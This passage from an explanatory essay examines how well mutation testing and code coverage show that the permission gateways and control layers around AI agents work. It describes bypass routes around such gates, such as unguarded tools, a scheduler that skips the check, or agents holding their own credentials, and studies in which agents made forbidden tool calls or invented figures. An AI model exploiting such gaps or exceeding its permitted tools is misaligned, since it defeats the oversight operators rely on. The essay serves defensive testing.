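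Ahmed, Schwass and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on the Competent Programmer Hypothesis*, tested the first assumption by trying to rebuild 835 real faults from chains of mutations. They fully recreated 7% of the faults, partly recreated 71%, and could not recreate the other 22%. The main obstacle was that some repairs involved something outside the method being changed. They conclude that the hypothesis seems to be true, because the successful chains were short, but that mutation tools lack important operators. Their figures support the second conclusion better, since they found short chains for only 7% of the faults.

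The coupling effect requires only that tests good enough to kill mutants also expose real faults, even if the mutants don't look like those faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known check of this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines of code, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared two versions of the developers' test suite that differed by one test, where only the stronger version exposed the fault. If the stronger version also killed mutants that the weaker one missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants.

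They found coupled mutants for 262 of the faults (73%). They judged that 25 of the other 95 needed stronger versions of existing operators and 7 needed new ones, together about 10% by the paper's rounding. No obvious operator could represent the remaining 63 (17% in the paper).

In 37 of those 63 cases the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and the repair rewrote or modified it. Another 7 came from code that should not have been there, often for a special case. An exemption left in a gateway, such as "skip the check for this tool", would be this kind of fault, and the usual mutation operators don't add exemptions. The others were calls to a similar but wrong method (5), numerical errors such as overflow (4), broken assumptions about a library (3), specific wrong constants (3), and what Just and colleagues call context sensitivity (4).

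Context sensitivity is much like the scheduler problem. In the paper's example, a charting program has a helper that checks whether some data exists before using it, but one part of the program reads the data directly. Other tests already kill every mutant inside the helper, so the test that exposes the direct read kills no additional mutants. Only 4 of the 357 faults were of this type. But the sample came from ordinary libraries for tasks such as charts and dates, where few faults involve a mandatory check, so it doesn't show that bypasses are rare in control layers.

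The study also shows that a test exposing a real fault may raise the score only slightly. When such a test executed no new statements, it killed only two additional mutants on average. In a program with 1,000 mutants, a suite that scores 98% leaves 20 alive, about as many as the tests for ten such faults would kill. Suites with higher scores did tend to detect more real faults, though researchers dispute how much of that is due to suite size. Using a larger collection of faults, Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022) confirmed in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults with Defects4J 2.0* that the coupling effect mostly holds and that testers need more mutation operators.

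*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants that Google had generated over six years. Google doesn't compute a mutation score, because running every mutant would take too much computation and developers would find the number hard to act on. Its system mutates only lines that a developer has just changed and that some test already covers, with one mutant per line. Reviewers see at most seven surviving mutants per file. In files where developers had seen more mutants, they wrote more tests, and later mutants were less likely to survive. Projects chose whether to join, so some of the difference may come from the kind of team that joins.

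To measure coupling, Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs and generated every mutant their operators allowed on the affected lines. For 1,043 of the bugs, or 70%, at least one mutant of the faulty version survived the existing tests but failed the test that the developer added with the repair. This standard is more demanding than that of Just and colleagues, who planted mutants only in repaired programs, because it counts only mutants that the developer could have seen before the repair. The difference matters for bypasses because deleting a repaired scheduler's new check produces a mutant that matches the old fault, but only after the developer has already found the bypass.

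They inspected 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs by hand. For 23 of them, no obvious mutation operator exists, which suggests that mutation cannot reproduce about 14% of all the bugs. Examples include small but valid changes to a configuration or environment, and mistakes in a specification or protocol. Running Microsoft's toolkit without its policy files would be a fault of this kind, since the code itself contains no error.

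Google's shortcuts also make sense for ordinary software but suit control layers less well. Its system suppresses mutants of logging statements, which developers usually consider a waste of time, but a monitor's log may be its only output. The system also skips lines that no test covers, so it would never produce the mutant that returns `ALLOW` after a crash, although Google's separate coverage report would flag that line.

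These findings limit the use of a mutation score as an estimate of *d*. Suppose a suite scores 90% and the developer initially put the chance of a bypass at 20%. If *d* is also 90%, a pass lowers that chance to 2.4%. But if no mutant represents a quarter of the possible bypasses, and the suite misses all of those, *d* is only 67.5% and the chance after a pass is 7.5%. For a suite that tests nothing outside the gateway, the unrepresented share could be far more than a quarter.

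### Do security faults behave alike?

Most of the faults in these studies were ordinary bugs, but Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants*, examined 45 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with a repair and at least one test that demonstrates the problem. They generated 16,409 mutants of the repaired programs with a tool that hides one word or symbol of the code and uses a small language model to fill the gap. They counted a mutant as mimicking a vulnerability if it failed exactly the same tests as the vulnerable program.

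By that definition, 646 mutants (3.9%) mimicked 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities. Under a looser standard that required only one shared failing test, mutants matched 40 of the 45. One of the mimicked vulnerabilities let an attacker use `.` or `..` in a web address to reach resources that should have been off limits, much as an agent might try to leave its workspace. The repair added a check on the finished address. A mutant that replaced one variable name made the program check the wrong text, and the vulnerability returned.

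The result is encouraging for faults inside a check, but it is weaker than it looks. Nearly half of the mutants (308 of 646) relate to one vulnerability. Most vulnerabilities have only one test demonstrating them, so failing "exactly the same tests" often means failing one test, which a mutant might do for an unrelated reason. Garg and colleagues also started from repaired code, so where the repair added a missing check, they had a check to break. Their table lists six vulnerabilities under permissions, access control, authentication or privilege management, and the mutants mimicked only two of them. That is too few cases to show that access-control faults are harder to mimic, but it gives no reason to assume the opposite.

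If few mutants resemble vulnerabilities, testers can write operators that produce more that do. Garg and colleagues describe earlier operators of this kind, including some that change users' roles, delete rules from an access-control policy or remove authorisation checks from a model of a web application.

### Mutants of authorisation rules

The simplest security operator removes a refusal. Hill applied it to a program that verifies bundles of evidence and should reject any bundle whose headline figures don't match its files. The program had 112 places where it could refuse a bundle. Hill disabled them one at a time, and the tests detected the change in only 37 cases, a score of 33%. Fixing four flaws that Hill had found by hand, and adding tests for them, did not increase the number of original refusals whose removal the tests detected. Writing a test for each refusal raised the score to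 94%, and later to 100% of a larger set of 146.

The 33% comes from a single program, Hill's own, so it is not an estimate for other software. But two of the flaws are directly relevant to bypass paths. One of the four found by hand was a missing check, so mutation analysis had no refusal to disable. Also, the version that scored 100% still accepted a bundle in which a file had been replaced with a link to an identical file outside the bundle. An outside engineer found that flaw, and Hill reproduced it.

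Testers can also mutate the policy instead of the code that enforces it. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system in which language models turn a written access policy into a graph of which users may do what to which resources. Its developers used eight mutation operators and generated 30 mutants per operator for each dataset. One operator removed a permission at random, and another added a permission that the policy did not mention. On the first run, the system's verifier missed the added permissions because it derived its tests from the sentences of the written policy, and none of those sentences covered them. The developers then patched the verifier.

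Anyone who writes one test per rule can have the same problem. Those tests show that each listed permission works and each listed prohibition holds, but they miss an extra permission that is on neither list. Finding it requires checking that every permission the system actually grants is justified by a rule. The same difficulty arises when a list of routes omits one.

Some recent designs for AI agents include mutants that remove the check from a route. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which covers who may see the information an agent has stored, lists an operator that skips authorisation when the agent looks up a record directly. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes mutants that test whether an agent's effects pass through the check at all. It also requires an expected reason for rejecting each mutant, and it doesn't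 count mutants that only corrupt an outer checksum. Otherwise, a program that rejects every damaged file would get credit for authorisation checks it never ran.

Another approach is to mutate the map of routes. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* reports 24 such mutants, five of which add a route around the gate. Its validator rejected all 24. This kind of mutant does represent the scheduler fault if the scheduler is on the map. The paper notes that killing the mutants does not show that the map matches the deployed system.

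*Matoi* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, tested three checking strategies on an inventory that omitted one program with direct write access. All three accepted the inventory as complete, and the omitted program made 45 unauthorised changes in 45 runs. The runs all used the same configuration, so they don't show how often inventories are wrong.

### Mutants written by language models

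Language models can produce faults that fixed operators cannot. Wang and colleagues compared language models with older tools on 851 real Java bugs. They counted a bug as detected if at least one mutant failed on the tests that reveal the bug, a looser standard than Just and colleagues' definition of coupling. The best combination of model and prompt detected 91% of the bugs, compared with 67% for Major, the tool that Just and colleagues used, and 40% for PIT, another widely used tool.

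Some of that advantage might come from memorization, because many of the bugs were public before the models were trained. Wang and colleagues therefore included 246 bugs from programming contests held in 2024, after the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4o ended. GPT-4o detected 85% of these bugs and Major detected 56%, so most of the advantage remained. However, about a quarter of GPT-4o's mutants did not compile, compared with about 3% of Major's.

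Models are much better at finding gaps in a test suite when they can read the tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave five models a short Python function and its tests, and asked them to add a subtle fault that every test would miss. They ran each mutant against a far larger hidden suite to confirm that it was faulty. The table shows how often a mutant passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, on two sets of programming problems.

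| Source of the mutants | HumanEval (164 problems) | MBPP (378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Language models that saw only the code | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Language models that also saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |

The suites were small, with about eight tests per problem in the first set and three in the second, so fewer mutants would probably survive a large suite. But the tests were the same in every row, and only the source of the mutants changed. A mutation score therefore depends on the mutants as well as the suite, and it is hard to interpret without the operators or prompt that produced them. A suite that kills nearly all the mutants from a rule-based tool may miss most of the faults written by someone who has read the tests.

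Those faults also give a better, though incomplete, idea of what an attacker who studies the tests might do. Kiele and colleagues told the models not to use arbitrary "magic numbers", so the faults had to look like ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker could plant a fault that responds to one secret value. The models also changed only the function they were given, so a model asked to mutate the gateway would leave the scheduler unchanged.

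## How strong are the test suites that guard AI agents?

Researchers have only recently begun to run mutation analysis on tests for agent software, and the scores so far are modest. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao report that a suite they had already checked and repaired caught five of ten faults specified by an outside reader. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) found that the best of three ordinary suites caught 56% of the faults that let an agent use a forbidden tool. Both experiments have serious limits, but Xu and Tao knew of no earlier score of this kind for a suite offered as evidence that an agent is fit to deploy.

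### A suite that passed the usual check

Developers who want to show that a test suite works usually run it on two versions of the software, one they believe is correct and one they know is broken. Xu and Tao examined how much this comparison shows, using the part of a chat program that rebuilds the conversation on the user's screen. The program shows the user's message at once, the server then acknowledges it, the agent's reply arrives as a separate event, and a periodic snapshot brings everything up to date. Networks repeat, delay and reorder such events, so the program has to drop duplicates, ignore events from other conversations and stop older updates from overwriting newer ones.

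Xu and Tao wrote a correct version, a version with six deliberate defects, and eleven checks. The correct version passed all eleven checks, while the defective version failed eight, passed two, and lacked the functions needed to run the remaining one. By the usual standard, this test suite works.

They then removed one mechanism from the correct version, the step that recognises a repeated event and ignores the second copy. All eleven checks still passed, including the two meant to catch repeated events.

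Two other features of the program had hidden the loss. First, the program rejects any numbered event whose number is not higher than that of the last event it applied. The duplicates in the tests were numbered, so the program rejected them before the missing step could matter. Second, the duplicates carried whole messages, which the program stores under each message's identifier, so a second copy that got through would only have replaced the first with an identical one. The version with six defects had lost these protections too, which is why the suite failed on it. Xu and Tao conclude that their checks for repeated events had been testing the order of events instead.

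The repair required one new input, an unnumbered fragment of streamed text that is sent twice. The program appends each fragment to a message, so when the step is missing, the user sees the text twice.

### Redundant guards can hide each other's failure

Control layers often have overlapping guards on purpose, so the same thing can happen to them. Suppose the developer of the eight-line gateway adds a sandbox that also blocks writes outside the workspace, and rewrites the tests to check the disk instead of the gateway's response. A test that tries to overwrite `/etc/hosts` now passes if either guard works, so every test would still pass if someone deleted the gateway's path check.

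The old tests, which compared the gateway's answer with the expected one, would have caught that deletion. The developer therefore needs both kinds of oracle. Checking the disk shows whether the write happened, and checking the gateway's answer shows whether the gateway stopped it. Alternatively, the developer can test the gateway and the sandbox separately, each with the other switched off.

In the earlier example of a gate and a sandbox that fail independently, losing the gate in this way would raise the share of dangerous actions that get through from one in a million to one in a thousand. Tests that check only the final effect would give the same results as before, so the loss could go unnoticed.

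### Ten faults from an outside reader

A challenge set is a collection of faults written by someone who did not design the tests and run against a suite that the developers have already frozen. After adding the twelfth check, Xu and Tao froze their suite and recorded its hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anybody edits them. They then obtained ten mutants from a critical reader of their draft paper, who knew how the program worked and what the checks were called but had not seen the test inputs. They built the mutants and ran the suite once on all ten, detecting five.

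To find out why five mutants survived, Xu and Tao ran every test input on both the correct version and each mutant. After each step, they compared the programs' internal state and what a user would see.

| Planted fault | Why the twelve checks missed it | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Treats conversation identifiers as equal if they differ only in capital letters | Never activated | An event for a conversation whose identifier differs only in capitals |
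| Lets an update with an equal version number undo a finished status | Never activated | An update with an equal version number, not a lower one |
| Lets an acknowledgement overwrite a fuller status | Never activated | An acknowledgement that arrives after the event it acknowledges |
| Drops duplicates of messages but not of other events | Changed the internal state, but nothing visible | A repeated event about the agent's run |
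| Remembers only the latest event when looking for duplicates | Changed the internal state, but nothing visible | A repeat that arrives after another event |

In the first three cases, the mutant's code ran but computed the same values as the correct code, so no oracle could have caught these faults on the existing inputs, however much of the program it inspected. In the last two cases, the program's record of past events was wrong, but no test checked it. The developer could catch these faults by inspecting the record or by finding an input that makes the error appear on the screen.

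A program can pass a long series of checks even when their inputs are very uninformative. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a program that translates processor instructions and had passed all 96 of its checks, but those checks had run its arithmetic on zeros. Processors can shift a number right in two ways, which treat negative numbers differently but both leave zero unchanged. Mutants that swapped one shift for the other therefore passed every check.

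Before writing any new tests, Xu and Tao listed seven ways inputs to the chat program can differ, such as whether an event has a number and whether a repeat comes immediately or later. The existing tests covered two of the seven. For each of the other five, they recorded a prediction of which mutant had survived because of the gap. They then wrote one input per gap and reused the existing oracles. All five predictions were right. Because only the inputs had changed, the result also shows that missing inputs were enough to explain every survivor, without any weakness in the oracles.

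Xu and Tao had sorted their checks into five families, such as isolation between conversations and correct ordering. Each of their own mutants failed checks only in the family it was written for, but the faults from the outside reader did not follow this pattern. Only a check from a different family caught one fault in the handling of duplicates, and only one check caught either of two unrelated faults in the handling of snapshots. A developer's report that every category of failure has tests is therefore little guide to which faults those tests would catch.

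### What a perfect score after repair is worth

With the five new checks, the suite kills all ten mutants. Xu and Tao report this as a result about the repair. They designed the new inputs by studying the five survivors, so the score confirms their diagnosis but does not show how well the suite would detect faults they have not seen. Even if the suite killed ten out of ten new faults drawn at random, its miss rate could still be as high as about 26%.

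Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how misleading such a score can be in *Bounded Loops*, a study of programs that check whether an agent has finished its task. They planted faults in finished work to create "mutants", then repaired the checking programs that accepted them. The repaired programs wrongly accepted none of 209 mutants, which taken at face value puts the miss rate below 1.8%. The researchers then froze the programs and generated new mutants with a different family of mutation operators, and the programs wrongly accepted 23.3% of them. The first set of mutants no longer contained any faults that the programs could miss. The researchers add that testing a checker on defects written by its own author "measures the author's internal consistency and nothing else".

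Five out of ten is also a weak estimate of the suite's detection rate. Even if the ten faults had been a random sample, the true rate could lie between about 19% and 81%. They were not random, because the reader was trying to get faults past the checks, so the suite might do better on ordinary mistakes. Xu and Tao wrote all the software for the experiment, and each mutant contains one fault written by hand.

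The program they tested also controls a display, not an agent's access. Some of its guards resemble an access check, since they must examine every event and reject some, but the experiment gives no score for a permission gate. One example is enough to support the experiment's stronger result, that a suite can pass on a correct version, fail on a broken one and still miss the removal of a whole safeguard.

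### Permission faults in agent workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh came closer to access control. They studied workflows in which several agents share the work, each with a list of tools it may use and a list of tools it must not. In their main example, a customer-service system, one agent receives the request and passes it to a second agent that answers common questions or a third that books seats. The agent that answers questions must not call `update_seat`, and software around the agents blocks the call if it tries.

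Kahani and Bagherzadeh altered the specifications of ten such workflows, with 49 agents and 47 tools, using fourteen mutation operators. Some operators remove or redirect a handoff between agents. Others give an agent the wrong tool, lift a restriction or delete an agent's instructions. This produced 1,084 mutants, which they tested in 29,601 agent runs. Because a language model may act differently each time, they ran each test three times and counted a mutant as killed only if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour.

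They compared three suites meant to resemble common practice with one that tests every item in the specification. The table shows the share of mutants each suite killed under three definitions of a kill.

| Test suite | Different tools, handoffs or refusals | Different outcome or order of steps | A forbidden tool call succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick tests (everything within two handoffs of the first agent) | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
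| Task tests (reach each agent, use one tool per agent) | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random 10% of all items | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Every item in the specification | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for a control layer because it covers 177 mutants in which an agent successfully made a call that the original specification forbids. The developer's quick tests missed 78 of these mutants, though they caught 92.5% of the faults in tool wiring.

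The difference arises because ordinary tests ask agents to do their jobs. When a tester asks a question and the agent answers it, the exchange doesn't show that the agent could also have changed somebody's seat. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that the three ordinary suites would catch none of these 177 faults if the model never made a forbidden call. The suites caught some because the model occasionally made one without being asked to.

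Tests can therefore miss a broken permission when the model behaves well, much as the numbering of events hid the missing step in the chat program. The broken permission becomes a risk later, when someone replaces the model or an attacker manipulates it. Tests of a gate should not depend on the model misbehaving on its own. They can explicitly request the forbidden action, as the full suite does, or use a script to send the forbidden call directly to the gate.

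### Removed restrictions and the full suite's perfect score

The ordinary suites did worst on mutants that delete a restriction, catching between 19% and 28% of them when judging by the outcome or the order of steps. These mutants do not create security holes, so the low catch rate is less alarming than it looks.

An agent can call a tool only if the tool is on its permitted list. One mutation operator moves a tool from the forbidden list to the permitted list, so the agent can then call it. The operator with the low scores deletes a tool from the forbidden list without adding it to the permitted list, so the agent still cannot call it. None of the 126 mutants of this kind in the experiment led to a successful forbidden call. A test can detect such a mutant only through a side effect, such as a different reply. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain the low scores partly by the fact that agents seldom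 try a forbidden action even when they are allowed to. That explanation fits the first operator better, where the ordinary suites caught between 49% and 62% by the same measure.

The low score is still a warning, because one guard again masks the loss of another. Nobody notices that the explicit prohibition is gone, so if a developer later adds the tool to the permitted list by mistake, nothing will block the call.

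The full suite was bound to score 100%, because the researchers counted a mutant only if at least one test of the altered item could detect it, and the full suite contains all of those tests. It serves as a baseline for how much the smaller suites miss of what tests of this kind can find.

This does not show that the full suite finds every fault. Of the 126 mutants that moved a tool to the permitted list, ten never led to a forbidden call in any run, so Kahani and Bagherzadeh left them out of the last column. Those ten also permitted the forbidden tool, and counting them would lower the full suite's score on this operator to 92%.

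The other scores have several limitations. The three ordinary suites were selected by simple rules, not taken from real developers, and they are much smaller than the full suite. In the customer-service example, the full suite has 13 tests, the task suite has five and the random suite has about one, so part of the gap in scores reflects size. All the runs used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model, and a different model might attempt forbidden calls more or less often.

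Chance could also have raised the scores. If an unaltered agent departs from its usual behaviour in one run out of five, at least two runs out of three would differ about 10% of the time, so a mutant that changes nothing could count as killed.

### Scripted tests and checks with nothing to check

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested a control layer without using a language model. The layer sits between an agent and outside suppliers and decides whether a call has authority, which supplier may carry it out and which data that supplier may see. They sent it scripted requests in 43 tests, then disabled five of its mechanisms one at a time.

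| Mechanism disabled | Tests that fail, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Check that the supplier is eligible | 15 |
| Refusal of calls without authority | 4 |
| Caution after an uncertain outcome | 3 |
| Removal of data the supplier should not see | 2 |
| Memory of calls already completed | 2 |

The suite caught all five faults, but Waghmare and Sufi say that such a small set cannot show that the suite is adequate. They picked the faults by hand, and removing a whole mechanism is a cruder fault than, say, a comparison that gives the wrong result only when two values are equal.

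If the layer stopped refusing unauthorised calls altogether, 39 of the 43 tests would still pass, so a developer who reports "43 tests pass" as evidence of access control is relying on only four of them. Waghmare and Sufi make a similar point about their own project, whose development suite passed 332 tests. They do not treat that number as a main result, and they argue that removing a mechanism and seeing one test fail is more informative than a large count of unsorted tests. They also note that an agent holding its own credentials for a supplier can bypass the layer entirely. None of the five mutants represents that case.

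The same study found a validator that accepted an empty set of test cases. When a company changes suppliers, the validator accepts the change only if every test case gives the expected result, and that condition is automatically true when there are no test cases.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check vacuous. They found 47 in their own catalogue, in code that had passed review and shipped. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the list of genuine ones, so it passed invented citations in unfamiliar formats without examining them.

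A test report should therefore state how many cases each check examined, and the developer should treat zero as a failure. The same goes for checks that a test program skips because the software lacks some function. Xu and Tao suggest blocking deployment when a check cannot run and a violation could not be undone.

### Faults in an agent's instructions

Some of an agent's rules exist only in its prompt, the written instructions the model receives. No software enforces them, but developers can test and mutate them. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) describes a method in which one coding agent writes tests from a specification and another revises the prompt until the tests pass. A third then writes faulty versions of the prompt, each designed to cause a particular failure, such as cancelling an order without first checking the customer's identity.

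Changing the wording of a prompt may not change what the agent does. Rehan's method therefore tries each faulty prompt, or mutant, on a separate case, called an activation probe, to confirm that the agent misbehaves. After five unsuccessful attempts, it drops that mutant from the score. About 87% of the intended faults passed this step.

Average scores for the four agents in the study ranged from 86% to 100%. Two kinds of mutant survived at least once. One made a data analysis agent invent figures, and the other made an assistant for technical incidents skip the written procedure it should have looked up. By contrast, when Kahani and Bagherzadeh deleted agents' instructions, the ordinary test suites detected the deletions only 27% to 38% of the time.

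The two results are hard to compare, and Rehan's scores may be too high. The specification that guides the tests also lists the failures that the mutants imitate, so the mutants are not an independent check on the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests, prompts and mutants and also ran the agents, so all of them may share its blind spots. Rehan acknowledges that dropping inactive mutants may make the suite look stronger than it is.

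Rehan also held back some of the tests while the coding agent worked on the prompt. After a change of requirements, seven of twelve attempts produced a prompt that passed every visible test. In all seven, the visible tests also killed every mutant, though the mutants covered only five to seven failures per agent. These agents passed only 78% of the hidden tests on average, but some of the hidden tests may be wrong, since a model wrote them.

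An average pass rate can hide a fault even when the tests reach it. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) describes seven mutants of an airline agent's configuration, one of which deletes the rule about cancellations within 24 hours. A suite detects a mutant only if its overall pass rate falls by more than 10 percentage points and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper notes that a fault can change only the scenarios it reaches. If 4 of 50 scenarios involve the deleted rule and the agent goes from passing all four to failing all four, the pass rate falls by 8 points and the suite misses the fault, though checking those scenarios separately would make it obvious. An overall pass rate is also the wrong measure for a control layer, because one forbidden action that succeeds is a failure whatever the average.

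### From a mutation score to a probability

Developers would like to turn a mutation score into *d*, the probability that the suite would catch a real fault. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, offers a theorem that does this for agents. Let τ be the suite's mutation score, δ the amount by which a harmful change alters the agent's behaviour, and δ₀ the average effect of a single mutation. Then

> P(the suite detects the change) ≥ τ(1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)).

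For a suite that scores 90%, this guarantees a 57% chance of catching a change as large as an average mutation, and about an 86% chance of catching one three times as large.

The proof treats the harmful change as a chain of *L* mutations, where *L* is at least δ/δ₀. The suite misses each mutation with probability at most 1 − τ. If the misses are independent, the suite misses the whole chain with probability at most (1 − τ)ᴸ. The formula above is a simpler, weaker version of that bound.

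The argument needs a strong form of the coupling effect, in which every harmful change breaks down into mutations that the operators can produce. Bhardwaj says that nobody has validated this at scale for agents. There is reason to doubt it for bypass paths, because AgentAssay's operators alter prompts, tools, models and the context that a model receives, but none of them removes a permission check or adds a route around one. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a scheduler that never calls the gateway.

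The independence assumption is also doubtful. If a test suite has a mutation score of 90% and its misses are independent, a chain of three mutations would get through once in 1,000 times. If one gap in the test inputs hides all three, the rate could be as high as one in ten. Misses do seem to cluster this way. In Xu and Tao's experiment, two of the five surviving mutations involved repeated events, and one new input caught both. The theorem shows what a developer would have to establish before quoting a mutation score as a probability, but no one has yet established it for agents.

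### What a frozen suite tells an outsider

Suppose two companies sell similar gateways. The first reports that 500 tests pass. The second reports that its 200 tests pass and that they caught fourteen of twenty faults, which an outside engineer specified after the company froze the tests on a stated date. It also publishes the six faults the tests missed.

The second report is more useful to a buyer, even though it sounds worse. The first company's report would look the same if its tests could hardly fail, whereas the second company's tests have correctly failed on fourteen faults that the test writers did not choose. The buyer can compare the six faults that the tests missed with their planned use of the product. If one of them makes the gateway ignore the difference between capital and lowercase letters in file names, that matters on a system where `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` are different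 files. The buyer can ask for the missing tests, or run the same twenty faults after each update to see whether the suite has become weaker.

The value of such a report depends on how the company ran the challenge. A hash shows that the tests have not changed since it was recorded, but not when it was recorded. The company should therefore publish the hash, or leave it with a third party, before anyone writes the faults. It should also list every fault it received, because it could otherwise raise its score by quietly discarding some as invalid or equivalent.

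Once the company has repaired the tests, it can't reuse the same faults to estimate the tests' strength. A new estimate requires new faults from someone who has not seen the old ones. Xu and Tao propose this as the next step for their seventeen-check suite.

Even a well-run challenge does not measure *d*. An outsider who looks for difficult faults will probably produce a lower score than ordinary mistakes would. But if the rules allow only changes to the gateway's existing code, the score could be far too high for a claim that nothing bypasses the gateway. The rules should also let the outsider add a tool, leave out a policy file or connect a new service without its check. If someone added an unguarded tool to the example gateway's system, all six tests would still pass, and the developer would then have a reason to look at the scheduler.

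## Does high code coverage show that a control has been tested?

High code coverage shows that the tests ran the control's code. It doesn't show that they verified the control's decisions, and it can't reveal a check that the control is missing. Developers like coverage because measuring it takes little computation. A tool records which parts of the program execute during a single run of the suite, whereas mutation analysis has to rerun tests for every mutant.

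### Statement, branch and condition coverage

Suppose an agent may write a file only if the file is in the workspace and the user has approved the write:

```python
def may_write(in_workspace, approved):
    answer = DENY
    if in_workspace and approved:
        answer = ALLOW
    return answer
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. One test in which both conditions are true executes every statement in the permission rule. The developer can then report 100% statement coverage without having tested any write that the rule should refuse.

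Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of possible decision outcomes that the tests produce. Full branch coverage requires the `if` to be true in one test and false in another, so the suite needs at least one refusal. For that refusal, the tester might choose a write that meets neither condition. Both tests would then pass even if the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and`, or had left out `approved`.

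Avionics rules require the most critical software to meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same. Suppose a control allows a write only if it has been approved and the file is inside the workspace. The tester starts with a write that meets both conditions, withdraws the approval and checks that the outcome changes. The tester then restores the approval, moves the file outside the workspace and checks again.

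| Criterion | Tests that satisfy it (in workspace / approved) | A fault that those tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | yes/yes | The rule allows every write |
| Branch coverage | yes/yes, no/no | `or` in place of `and` |
| MC/DC | yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes | A third condition that the programmer left out |
| Every combination | yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes, no/no | A third condition that the programmer left out |

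A rule with *n* separate conditions usually needs *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ to cover every combination. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests rather than 1,024, so MC/DC is worth using for a permission rule with several conditions. But suppose the policy also forbids writes during a software update, and the programmer left that out. The code has no condition about updates, so neither MC/DC nor testing every combination requires a test during one.

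### A test that runs every line and checks nothing

The following test executes all eight lines of the example gateway and takes every branch:

```python
def test_gateway():
    gateway("file", {"path": "/work/notes.txt"})
    gateway("file", {"path": "/etc/hosts"})
```

The first call runs the lines that allow a write and the second runs the lines that refuse one, so the test has 100% coverage. But it doesn't check the result of either call, so it fails only if the gateway crashes. It would pass even if the gateway allowed everything, and it would kill none of the eight non-equivalent mutants in the earlier table, which gives it a mutation score of zero.

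Coverage tools don't reveal when tests fail to check the important results. Batchelder warns in *Flaws in coverage measurement* that no tool will, but mutation analysis does. Real suites seldom check nothing at all, but many tests check one result while running a lot of other code, and the coverage report counts all of it.

### Does coverage predict how many faults a suite catches?

In 2014, two groups of researchers reported seemingly opposite findings at the same conference on how well coverage indicates a test suite's strength.

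In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) took five large Java programs and their developers' tests. From each program's tests, they randomly drew 1,000 smaller suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, and so on, up to 3,000 where the program had enough), for 31,000 suites in total. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

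The study compared test suites' coverage with the number of mutants they killed, using Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. If τ is 1, the suite with higher coverage always kills more mutants, and if τ is 0, coverage doesn't help predict which suite kills more. With no adjustment for suite size, τ for statement coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on the program. At 0.95, the rankings agree on about 97 or 98 of every 100 pairs of suites.

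However, a larger suite tends to run more code and kill more mutants, so size alone could produce this agreement. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, τ always fell. It dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, and from about 0.85 to roughly zero for Joda Time, a date library. They describe the typical correlation as low to moderate and advise developers against using a fixed coverage figure as a target.

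Stricter criteria did not help, since statement coverage, branch coverage and a criterion close to MC/DC ranked the suites in almost the same order. But this result is for whole programs. MC/DC requires nothing beyond branch coverage when a decision has a single condition, so a program-wide figure could easily hide MC/DC's value for the few permission rules that combine several conditions.

Inozemtseva and Holmes treated any mutant that the developers' full suite could not kill as equivalent to the original program, a common shortcut with programs this large. Their scores therefore excluded faults in code that no test runs. This matters for control layers because coverage is most useful for those faults.

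Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, compared projects instead of suites, measuring the developers' own suite in each of more than 200 open-source Java projects. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed with an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. In their model, a suite that executes 80% of the statements kills about 70% of the mutants. For automatically generated suites, R² was 0.72.

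The R² of 0.94 somewhat overstates the fit, because Gopinath and colleagues forced their line through zero, which usually raises R². Their choice was reasonable, since a suite that runs no code kills no mutants. Kendall's τ, which does not depend on the line, was still 0.82. Branch coverage did slightly worse than statement coverage. One likely reason is that it counts all branches equally, even though a branch with twenty statements has more places for a fault than a branch with one.

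These two studies made different comparisons. Gopinath and colleagues' result suggests that a project with 90% coverage probably has a stronger test suite than a project with 30%, which is useful to someone choosing between products. Inozemtseva and Holmes's result suggests that among suites of 300 tests for one program, the one with the highest coverage may be little better than the rest.

### The same dispute about mutants

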